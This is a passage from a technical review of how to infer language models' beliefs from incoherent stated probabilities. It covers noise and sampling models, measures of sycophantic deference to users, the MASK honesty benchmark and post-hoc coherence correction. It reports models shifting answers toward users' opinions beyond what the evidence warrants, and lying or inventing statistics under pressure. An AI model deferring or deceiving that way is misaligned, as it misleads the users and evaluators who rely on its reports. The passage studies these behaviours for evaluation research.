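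In Costello and Watts's experiments, the first combination of people's answers averaged close to zero, and combinations of the second kind had a roughly constant bias. Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb can't easily explain this, because they would have to bias four separate answers by just the right amounts. This is a good argument for a shared distortion, but not for misread memories in particular, because the slope of the line drops out of all these combinations and any straight line would produce the same pattern.

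### Small samples and a cautious prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach the same averages without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines *N* instances and counts the number *S* in which the event happens. Reporting *S*/*N* would be rash when *N* is small, since someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which hit, would have to report a 100% chance of hitting. The person therefore combines the count with a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before counting anything. The prior is a symmetric beta distribution, Beta(β, β), and it has the same effect as adding β imaginary instances on each side:

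report = (*S* + β)/(*N* + 2β)

With β = 1, the coconut thrower reports 2/3. Since *S* is *N* × *p* on average,

expected report = (*N* × *p* + β)/(*N* + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). Eight instances with β = 1 give *d* = 0.1, as do four with β = 0.5 and 80 with β = 10. Average answers depend only on the ratio β/*N*, which is 0.125 in all three cases.

The two theories differ on whether the pull toward 50% is a mistake. Zhu and colleagues consider it a sensible correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate, though the estimates are no longer coherent. The evaluator recovers the same beliefs under either theory. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues treated beliefs as unknowns, estimating three numbers for each pair of weather events from answers to 20 questions about the pair.

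Conditional questions, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, distinguish the theories because the noise model treats the answer as a ratio of two noisy counts, while the Bayesian Sampler treats it like any other probability. The Bayesian Sampler fit people's average answers better for 40 of 59 participants in one experiment and 52 of 84 in another. Results for the spread of individual answers were more mixed.

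### What repeated answers add

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, look at how much a person's answers vary when the same question comes up again. Write *m* for the average report, and suppose that the person draws *N* fresh instances each time. The variance of the reports is then

*m*(1 − *m*)/*N* if the person misreads instances

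[*m*(1 − *m*) − *d*(1 − *d*)]/*N* if the person applies a prior

Plotting the variance against *m*(1 − *m*) for many questions gives a straight line with slope 1/*N* in both cases. The line's intercept is zero if the bias comes from misreading and negative if it comes from a prior. β can then be calculated from *N* and *d*. For a belief of 50%, the Bayesian Sampler's reports have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points with *N* = 8 and β = 1, and 4.5 points with *N* = 80 and β = 10. Sundh and colleagues found that people's answers fit a model of small samples adjusted by a prior.

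These extra quantities are of limited help in identifying beliefs, because recovering *p* requires only *d*, which the averages already give. Under the Bayesian Sampler, however, the variance gives a second estimate of *d* that doesn't need logically related questions. If the two estimates disagreed, the Bayesian Sampler would be wrong.

### An early test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all long since superseded. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and the rest about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, they asked the models for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined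 the answers into eight sums that should equal zero.

The results resembled those for people. The two sums with as many added as subtracted terms were close to zero, the four with one extra added term were positive, and the two with two extra added terms were larger still. Within each model family, the larger model deviated less from zero. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as in the Bayesian Sampler.

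The match is real, but it is weak evidence about beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the answers don't favour the Bayesian Sampler over the noise model, and that a person who always answered 50% would produce a similar pattern of deviations. Such answers correspond to *d* = 0.5. The eight sums also don't depend on the slope of the line, so they can't test the noise model's requirement that an event and its negation sum to 1. Answers near 0% or 100% have little room to vary on one side, so many processes would make them vary less than answers near 50%.

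Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can amount to inferring the hidden process behind a text, which in this case would be the probability of the event in question. Their derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports the probability it has inferred, so it can't show that the answers reveal beliefs. The derivation also substitutes the prompt for the Bayesian Sampler's *N* instances, although a question about Greece contains no instances to count.

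### Sampling or only a pull toward 50%

Language models sample tokens, so the spread of their written numbers depends partly on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the spread is almost zero, so the variance formula implies a very large *N*. Keeping the same *d* would then require a very large β, but a prior equivalent to thousands of imaginary instances is not a sensible correction for a small sample. The same problem arises for GPT-OSS-120B, whose repeated answers were mostly identical.

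A better test would vary how long a model reasons. If reasoning works by imagining instances, longer reasoning should reduce both the spread of the stated probabilities and their pull toward 50%, while changing the temperature should mainly affect the spread.

Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, shows that the formula can fit well without any evidence of sampling. Its three separate yes-or-no probabilities for the labels sum to 1.141, and the noise model predicts 1 + *d*, so *d* would be 0.141. The noise model then predicts an average of 0.38 for a single label, whose average belief must be 1/3, and 0.62 for "either Y or Z". Both match the averages implied by Li and colleagues' figures. But "not X", which is equivalent to "either Y or Z", gets about 0.67, with no pull toward 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the excess in both the three-label sum and the "not X" pairs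 to Jev giving single-label statements too high a probability. That explains the "not X" answers better than noise does, but it doesn't explain the low answers for "either Y or Z".

### When combinations have more noise

In the simple noise model, people commit the conjunction fallacy, rating "*A* and *B*" above *A*, only when random variation reverses the two reports, which happens at most half the time. Costello and Watts (2017) point out in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the rate is 80% or more for some events. An extended noise model therefore raises the probability of misreading from *d* to *d* + Δ*d* for events joined by "and" or "or". Zhu and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that people draw fewer instances for these events, since each instance takes longer to check.

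The last column of the table uses Δ*d* = 0.05. The sum that was zero is now 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.22 − 0.57 = −0.03. In general, it equals 2Δ*d* × (P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1), which is negative for unlikely events and positive for likely ones. It can still average zero over a mix of likely and unlikely events, so an average near zero doesn't show that all events have the same noise. The *But* check leaves 0.13 instead of 0.10, and an evaluator who took 0.13 as *d* would slightly misjudge every belief. Even averaged reports can now show the conjunction fallacy. A belief of 0.05 in hail gives an average report of 0.14, while a belief of 0.04 in hail with wind gives about 0.18.

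The evaluator can still identify the beliefs by estimating the two amounts of noise separately. The reports for three simple outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, sum to 1 + *d*. The reports for the four combinations of rain or no rain with wind or no wind sum to 1 + 2(*d* + Δ*d*), or 1.30 in the example. But the evaluator also has to know which events the model treats as combinations. "The bill passes this year or later" and "the bill passes at some point" describe the same event, but only the first contains an "or".

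Potash's results are evidence against using a single correction for all models. Suppose a claim has two independent parts and a model believes there is a 50% chance that each is true. With *d* = 0.1, it reports 50% for each part but 30% for the whole claim, instead of 25%. A pull toward 50% always raises the stated probability of the whole claim relative to those of its parts, provided the model gives 0% to the whole claim when told that a part is false.

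Potash tested claims made of several linked parts. When the prompts stated every number, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher in log-odds than those implied by its other probabilities. When the prompts used words instead of numbers, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were 0.19 higher than implied, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's were 0.32 lower, the opposite of what a pull toward 50% predicts. For almost every model, most of the incoherence that remained after rewording varied from item to item instead of going in one direction, so a uniform correction would probably remove little of it.

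### GPT-5 compared with people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, judged how likely Trump or Biden was to win particular states and combinations of states. For each person, GPT-5 took on a persona with the same age, gender, education and home state and answered the same 78 questions.

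| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1, Trump or Biden wins a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1, four combinations of results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "And" judgments with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgments with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |

A disjunction fallacy means rating "*A* or *B*" as less likely than *A* or less likely than *B*. In the noise model, the probabilities given to the four combinations should add up to 1 plus twice the noise. GPT-5's total is close to 1, so its noise would be almost zero. The human total is too high for the model to explain easily, because even answers that are pure noise should add up to only 2 on average.

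GPT-5 committed even fewer fallacies when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election, so knowing who won doesn't explain why it committed so few. They conclude that the fallacies it did commit don't come from noise, because its answers varied little and its personas' scores for the two fallacies had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. They liken this to an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which considering one event changes how a person judges the next.

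Neither result rules out noise. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When judging Biden's chances in a state, it could see its answer about Trump in the same state and only had to subtract that answer from 100. It could no longer see most of these answers when it judged combinations. If it then estimated the states afresh, differences between the new and earlier estimates could produce fallacies.

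The correlation also has a simpler explanation. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the negation of "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 45% chance of winning Ohio but a 50% chance of winning both states, a conjunction fallacy of five points. If its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, it gives Trump a 55% chance of winning Ohio but only a 50% chance of winning at least one of the two states, a disjunction fallacy of five points. Every conjunction fallacy then has a matching disjunction fallacy, and vice versa, whatever caused it. This would also explain why the two fallacies occur at almost equal rates.

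### Calibrating against an outside reference

The psychological models can be used without correct answers because they assume that beliefs are coherent and that the form of distortion is known. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* does not assume coherent beliefs. It treats the distribution of a model's responses as an indirect measurement, like a reading from an uncalibrated instrument.

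In one of its examples, a model reads a patient's record and gives a probability of 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When the prompt is reworded, the probabilities change to 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing here, so the method adds their probabilities and gets 0.60 both times. To convert this total into the probability that the case is urgent, the evaluator needs many cases for which the correct probability given the evidence is defined independently of the language model. The evaluator fits a correction on some of these cases and tests it on others.

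The paper tested this on simulated scenarios whose correct probabilities were known exactly, using GPT-4.1-mini and another small OpenAI model. For each model, the paper fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on another 100. The corrected estimates recovered the correct probabilities in new scenarios and were largely stable when the wording changed, but they still depended on the order of the evidence.

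No correction works if different correct probabilities produce the same reading. If the reading responds only weakly to the evidence, correcting it magnifies errors. These limits also apply to the noise model. When *d* = 0.4, the slope 1 − 2*d* is only 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the average report becomes an error of five points in the recovered belief.

The outside reference identifies the correct probability, and the paper explicitly claims no access to a model's "true belief". A mistaken belief reported faithfully and a correct belief reported inaccurately can need the same correction. To calibrate for belief, the evaluator would need cases where the model is known to believe the correct probability. Simulated scenarios that state every number come close, but the model can simply calculate the answers, as it can with the fair wheel.

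## Separating deference to the user from response to evidence

The models of judgment in the last section assume that distortion depends only on the question, but an answer can also depend on who is asking. Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing this year. In a fresh session, the user adds "I think it will pass", and the model answers 75%. The model may be deferring to the user, or it may be treating the opinion as evidence, which is sensible if the user follows politics closely. In the stock forecasts, the person with a gut feeling also claimed to know little about forecasting, so the remark was easy to dismiss, but most opinions provide some evidence. *Sycophancy* is the part of the shift that goes beyond what this evidence justifies, so an evaluator can't measure it without estimating how much the opinion should change the model's answer.

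### What comparing contexts can identify

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are convenient here because evidence has an additive effect on them. Evidence that doubles the odds adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever they were before.

Write *b* for the log-odds of the model's belief and *s*ᵢ for the shift that context *i* adds. The log-odds of the report are then

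*r*ᵢ = *b* + *s*ᵢ

and the difference between two contexts is

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = *s*₁ − *s*₂

The reports alone can't determine the belief *b*, because they all stay the same if we raise every shift by some amount and lower *b* by that amount. Adding contexts doesn't help, because each one adds an unknown shift along with its equation. To recover the belief, the evaluator has to assume that some context is neutral, meaning its shift is zero.

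Suppose the model answers 60% when the user mentions that a colleague expects the bill to pass. The last three columns of the table give three explanations of the answers. Each number in these columns is the factor by which the context multiplies the odds of the belief.

| Context | Stated probability | Odds | Belief 50% | Belief 40% | Belief 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
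| Colleague expects passage | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| User expects passage | 75% | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the first explanation, the model reports its belief when nobody offers an opinion. In the second, it always leans toward passage. In the third, it understates its confidence until the user agrees with it. Multiplying the odds is the reweighting of Case 3 applied to two outcomes, so the answers within each context can also be coherent.

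These explanations keep the belief fixed. If the opinion is evidence, the belief should change too, and the report becomes *b* + *e* + *s*, where *e* is the change the opinion justifies. Suppose the user would predict passage 80% of the time if the bill is going to pass and 40% of the time if it isn't. The opinion then doubles the odds of passage, so a model that started at 50% should answer 67%. If it answers 75% instead, its odds have tripled, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is deference, provided the no-opinion context is neutral. If the user is a well-connected lobbyist, the two figures might be 90% and 30%. The opinion would then triple the odds, and 75% would be the right answer.

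### A third party's opinion as a control

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to estimate how much an opinion counts as evidence by attributing it to someone else. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome using three prompts. The first gives a piece of evidence and no opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur because of that evidence. The third replaces the name with "I". Their descriptive measure of deference to the user is the difference in log-odds between the second and third answers.

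The experiments used three tasks without certain answers: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, with the country where it takes place as the evidence. The models are all small or superseded. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds.

| Model | No opinion to user | No opinion to third party | Third party to user |
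|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 would move an answer from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.08 would move it to 52%. The control matters most for GPT-4o-mini. Without it, the whole 0.40 shift would seem to come from the user's influence, but a stranger's opinion produces a shift four-fifths as large. The smallest Llama model responds to the user's opinion but not to the stranger's.

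The last column measures deference to the user only if the two opinions are equally good evidence. This means that the chance of predicting the outcome when it will happen, divided by the chance of predicting it when it won't, must be the same for both people. This is doubtful for conversations, because a user who pastes one in may have taken part in it, while "Emma" has no stated connection to it. It is more plausible for moral judgments, where each opinion is perhaps one data point about what people find acceptable. An evaluator could check by asking the model, in separate sessions, how often a user and a named stranger would be right. If the model rates them as equally reliable but shifts its answer more toward the user's opinion, the extra shift is inconsistent with those ratings.

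For the subtraction to work, the third party's opinion must also cause no deference. Atwell and colleagues expect it to cause some, because a user who mentions only one opinion may be hinting that they agree with it. Subtracting the third party's effect would then remove part of the deference along with the response to evidence.

The first column of results has a further problem. The no-opinion prompt begins "Suppose we know that the following happens", which presents the evidence as established. The other prompts mention the evidence only as someone's reason for a belief. A model may reasonably treat the evidence as less certain in those prompts, which would hide some of the opinion's effect. The second and third prompts use the same wording, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

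Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers, with the same target answer in all three conditions. The gap between the user's effect and the third party's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, mostly because the model began to follow the third party too, whose effect rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total effect of the user's opinion was still 0.78.

### Error against Bayes' rule

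The second measure in *BASIL*, which Atwell and colleagues call normative, compares the model's answer with one computed from its other answers. They ask the model for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. The measure is how much the typical distance between the model's stated probability and this one changes when the user's opinion is included.

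The standard leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that correctly treated a knowledgeable user's opinion as evidence would be marked as less accurate for departing from the standard. Deference can also look like an improvement. If Bayes' rule gives 67%, a model that moves from 60% to 70% because of the user's opinion cuts its error from seven points to three, while one that moves from 70% to 80% raises its error from three points to thirteen.

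When the opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's answer, the model's error rose by 0.097 if the original answer was above the standard and fell by 0.104 if it was below. Atwell and colleagues call the second effect a "compensatory distortion", but it follows almost entirely from arithmetic, since raising a number brings it closer to a higher target unless it overshoots.

The models were also far from the standard before anyone gave an opinion, with root mean squared errors ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral. Over all cases, the user's opinion changed no model's error by more than 0.06. Because the errors were already so large, the measure reflects the models' general inconsistency more than their deference.

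### Opposite opinions

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare two opposite opinions instead of an opinion and its absence. They add a nudge toward an answer, such as "I think maybe it's A", and in a separate prompt the matching nudge away from it. Their score is

*S* = log₁₀[(P(A | nudge toward A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ)]

Here P is the share of prompts to which the model answers A, and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the direction of the nudge makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answers A ten times as often when nudged toward it.

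They tested six models on 500 items from each of three sources: moral disputes from Reddit, choices between two answers to a question, and contested debate questions. On the moral disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Answers generally moved more when the user sounded certain than when the user sounded doubtful, and commands moved them most consistently. When choosing between two answers, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.28 for hesitant commands and 1.83 for confident ones, but almost zero when the nudge was a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes moved against the nudge, averaging −0.35 on debate questions when the user sounded certain.

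The sizes of these scores need careful interpretation. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, is close to the formula's maximum. It implies that the model chose A about 93% of the time when nudged toward it and never when nudged away. A single A among the 500 answers to the second prompt would have cut the score to about 2.7. The score also depends on which answer counts as A. If a model answers A 90% of the time after one nudge and 60% after the other, its score is 0.18. Counting the other answer as A changes the shares to 40% and 10%, and the score to 0.60, although the behaviour is the same. A difference in log-odds would have the same size under either labelling.

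A user's opinion is evidence in whichever direction it points, so nudging a model in opposite directions doesn't separate deference from response to evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a user's certainty adds no new content, so a rational model should ignore it. Their argument is reasonable when the user has seen only what the model has seen, as in choosing between two printed answers, but wrong when the user may know more.

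With stated probabilities, though, pairs of this kind could help identify the model's belief before it saw the opinion. Suppose the model gives the bill 80% (odds of 4) when the user expects passage and 50% (odds of 1) when the user expects failure. If the two opinions shift the log-odds equally in opposite directions, the original odds must be 2, a probability of 67%, and each opinion doubles or halves those odds. The calculation needs no neutral prompt and works however much of each shift is a response to evidence, but it requires the shifts to be equal and opposite. If the model answers 50% when nobody gives an opinion, either the shifts aren't symmetric or the no-opinion prompt isn't neutral.

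### Which wordings move answers

Another way to tell evidence from deference is to vary how much the opinion should count. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) did this in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, using about 42,600 factual questions and 14 open-weight models. They supplied a correct or incorrect answer in 21 wordings, including claims of expertise, statements of doubt and attributions to a friend, an article or ChatGPT.

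Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 between users who claimed relevant expertise, claimed unrelated expertise or denied having any. The difference should have been much larger if models treated opinions purely as evidence, because an expert's opinion is better evidence than a novice's. Threats to evaluate the model and pleas not to disappoint the user mattered just as little as expertise. How sure the user sounded made more difference, and "not very sure" was the least persuasive wording. One could defend ignoring claims of expertise because anyone can make them, but the same reason applies to claims of being very sure.

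The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, it cut average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28. The next most effective wording, which attributed the answer to an unnamed expert, cut accuracy by 0.16. "We" gives the model little more evidence than "I" would, so the larger drop looks like deference, but the question also asks for the opinion just stated, which makes X a correct reply. Seo and colleagues recognise that the wording may change the task. Their variant that ends "What do you think the answer is?" is a fairer test of shared opinions.

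Averaged over topics, the models gave up 20% of their correct answers after a user made an incorrect suggestion, but replaced 53% of their incorrect answers after a user made a correct one. The difference could mean that the models recognise a right answer when they see it. They were probably also less sure of their incorrect answers, and the same shift in log-odds changes an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one.

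### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

All these methods need some standard for how far evidence should move a model. One candidate is the model's usual response to evidence that has nothing to do with the user's wishes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this response using token probabilities. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". Comparing Jane Austen with William Shakespeare, Bayes' rule requires

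change in log-odds = ln[P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

Imran and colleagues computed both sides from separate runs of the model for 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two sides. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose with model size. GPT-4 had done poorly on Fluri and colleagues' earlier check of Bayes' rule, which suggested that coherence did not improve with size. Imran and colleagues suspect that this check, which measured the size of errors, penalised models for making more confident predictions.

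A correlation can't show whether updates are the right size, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The fitted slope is more useful. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1, and every model in the main comparison had a slope below 0.5. Part of the shortfall may come from noise in the right-hand side of the equation, which flattens the fitted line. If the models do under-update on ordinary evidence, they can defer to a user and still move less than the user's opinion warrants. The models were trained only to predict text, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

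Other studies find different errors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models overreact to new data, mostly in their first update. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models came close to the answers implied by their own estimates, but that the order of the questions substantially changed what they reported. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updates inferred from models' internal states were closer to Bayes' rule than the models' stated updates in the early rounds of a game, and updating worsened as the games went on. An evaluator therefore can't assume that models update at one general rate and correct for it.

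*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on invented protein classes with known probabilities, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. But a user's opinion comes without a stated error rate, so even a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly must decide how reliable the user is, and it can defer by setting that reliability too high.

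Bayesian updating may also be a faulty standard. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the *information processing gap*. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the tasks than exact Bayesian updating.

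Bayes' rule is optimal when its inputs are right, so any fault must lie in the inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly. Alternatively, the models' beliefs may be better than the probabilities they state for the separate inputs. Either way, the probability that Bayes' rule produces from a model's stated inputs is not necessarily what the model should believe, and *BASIL*'s normative measure relies on such a probability.

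### Neighbouring facts and resistance to pressure

If consistency reflects a firm belief, it should predict how well an answer withstands pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when other supposed agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

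Xu and colleagues then asked about an average of eight related facts for each question. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related facts. Among questions that a model had always answered correctly, they compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. When other agents gave or discussed a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom group. For the version that reasons first, accuracy fell by 11.3% and 22.6%, and the two other models showed similar gaps.

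Knowledge of neighbouring facts therefore predicts resistance, though many answers in the top group still changed. Because the score depends on correct answers, it isn't quite a test of coherence. A model with a detailed and consistent but false picture of Viana's career would score badly. An evaluator also needs the right answers to calculate the score, so can't use it for open forecasts.

The result may reflect differences in initial confidence rather than less deference on subjects that models know well. A model can answer correctly 30 times out of 30 at different levels of confidence. Even one with a 95% chance of answering correctly each time would get all 30 right about one time in five. If the pressure always divided the odds of the correct answer by 20, a probability of 95% would fall to 49%, but one of 99.9% would fall only to 98%. Good answers about neighbouring facts may therefore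 identify the questions on which the model was surer to begin with. Some of the drop in probability may also be reasonable, since agreement among several agents is evidence unless there is reason to distrust them.

### Agreement across neutral prompts

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to lie about a proposition, and three other prompts ask about the same proposition without pressure. A second language model judges whether each reply clearly affirms or denies the proposition, and vague remarks such as "some people say" don't count. If the neutral replies are consistent, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. It counts a reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the belief is false. It puts evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief in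 a separate category.

The benchmark has over 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In some, the situation encourages the model to deny a well-known fact. Others ask it to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases before the researchers intervened in its activations.

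The comparison has the same limit as the two contexts at the start of this section. If the model's belief stays the same throughout, a contradiction shows that at least one reply misreports it. To attribute the misreport to the pressure, we must assume that the other prompts are neutral. Agreement among three prompts shows only that they shift the replies in similar ways, or too little to turn a yes into a no. A model that had learned to give the same false answer whenever someone asked directly would pass as honest.

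Answers can also agree by chance. A model that guessed yes or no at random would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, and the benchmark could then record a belief that the model doesn't have. In one kind of example, the evaluator assumes that the model accepts facts supplied privately in the prompt, and doesn't ask what it believes. A model that continues a false draft may be writing in someone else's voice, in which case the contradiction is real but calling it a lie is debatable.

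The neutrality assumption is easier to defend for well-known facts. The model has probably learned the truth in training, and if its direct answers are also true, any bias in them would have to favor the truth in case after case. *The MASK Benchmark* reports accuracy separately from honesty, so an evaluator can check whether the direct answers are true. An evaluator can't do this for next year's vote on a bill, because the outcome isn't known yet.

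## Making a model's probabilities coherent by correction or training

The methods so far let an evaluator draw inferences from a model's answers without changing them. A developer can also make the answers coherent, either by correcting them afterwards or by training the model. If the model has coherent beliefs that its reporting process distorts, this might remove the distortion. It might also produce coherent answers that don't reflect anything the model believed before.

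### Correcting forecasts with related questions

Paleka and colleagues, whose benchmark of ten consistency checks appeared earlier, also built ArbitrageForecaster. To forecast an event, it writes related questions and gets a model's answer to each one separately. It treats the answers as market prices, calculates how a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would move those prices, and reports the new price for the original question. When two answers imply different probabilities for the same event, the new price is the average of those probabilities in log-odds, so answers of 50% and 60% to two wordings of a question become about 55%.

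The corrected forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system corrects the first answer to 55% using the second, but corrects the second to 65% using the third. Applying the system to its own output reduces such gaps, but the cost grows very quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that all ten checks with four rounds would cost $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini.

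The table shows the average violation on the betting measure for the news questions. Each of the last three columns gives the result of four rounds of correction with a single check.

| Check | Uncorrected | *Negation* | *Paraphrase* | *ExpEvidence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
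| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| AndOr | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| All checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting with *Negation* cut the failure rate on that check from 43% to 9%, but it made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. The five checks that got worse are the only five that include a question about events happening together, probably because the negation of such a question is hard to judge. Suppose the model gives 50% to a bill passing, 40% to a court suspending it if it passes, and 20% to both, which is coherent. Asked whether it is false that both will happen, the model answers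 60%, which implies 40% for both. The correction raises the 20% to 29%, and the three answers now fail *Cond*.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains did not reliably spread to other checks or to accuracy. That is clearly true of *Negation*, but correction with *ExpEvidence* reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. However, it also combined 13 answers instead of using one, and averaging more answers usually improves a forecast even when the answers are not logically related. Asking the original question 13 times and averaging the answers would have been a useful comparison.

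### A guarantee about the total score

The loss of accuracy seems to conflict with the theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* for every continuous *proper* scoring rule, one under which forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, the better set is the nearest coherent one, as measured by the sum of squared differences.

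If a model answers 60% both for a bill passing and for it not passing, the nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%. If the bill passes, the original answers have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. The corrected answers have squared errors of 0.25 each, for a total of 0.50. The correction reduces the total error but increases the error on the first answer from 0.16 to 0.25.

ArbitrageForecaster reports only the corrected answer to the original question, and Paleka and colleagues scored only that answer. If GPT-4o-mini answers plain questions more accurately than negated ones, the correction makes the scored answers worse while improving the unscored ones. The system also combines answers in log-odds, which guarantees a better total score under the logarithmic rule but not under the Brier rule. For example, it replaces answers that imply 1% and 50% for the same event with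 about 9%. If the event happens, the sum of the squared errors rises from 1.23 to 1.65. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, so the best correction depends on the scoring rule.

The proof also bears on beliefs. Let *f* be the stated probabilities, *g* the nearest coherent set and *y* any coherent set. Predd and colleagues use the inequality

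distance(*y*, *g*) ≤ distance(*y*, *f*) − distance(*g*, *f*)

where each distance is a sum of squared differences. If *y* is the actual outcome, coded in zeros and ones, this is the guarantee about the Brier score. But *y* can equally be the model's beliefs, provided they are coherent. Moving to the nearest coherent set therefore always brings the answers, taken together, closer to those beliefs.

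The correction brings the reports closer to the beliefs when more of the distortion shows up as incoherence. In the straight-line distortion of Case 1, it removes 64% of the squared distance between the three reports and the beliefs. If the model that answered 60% twice believes 90%, the squared distance falls only from 0.34 to 0.32. In Case 3, the reports are already coherent, so the correction doesn't change them.

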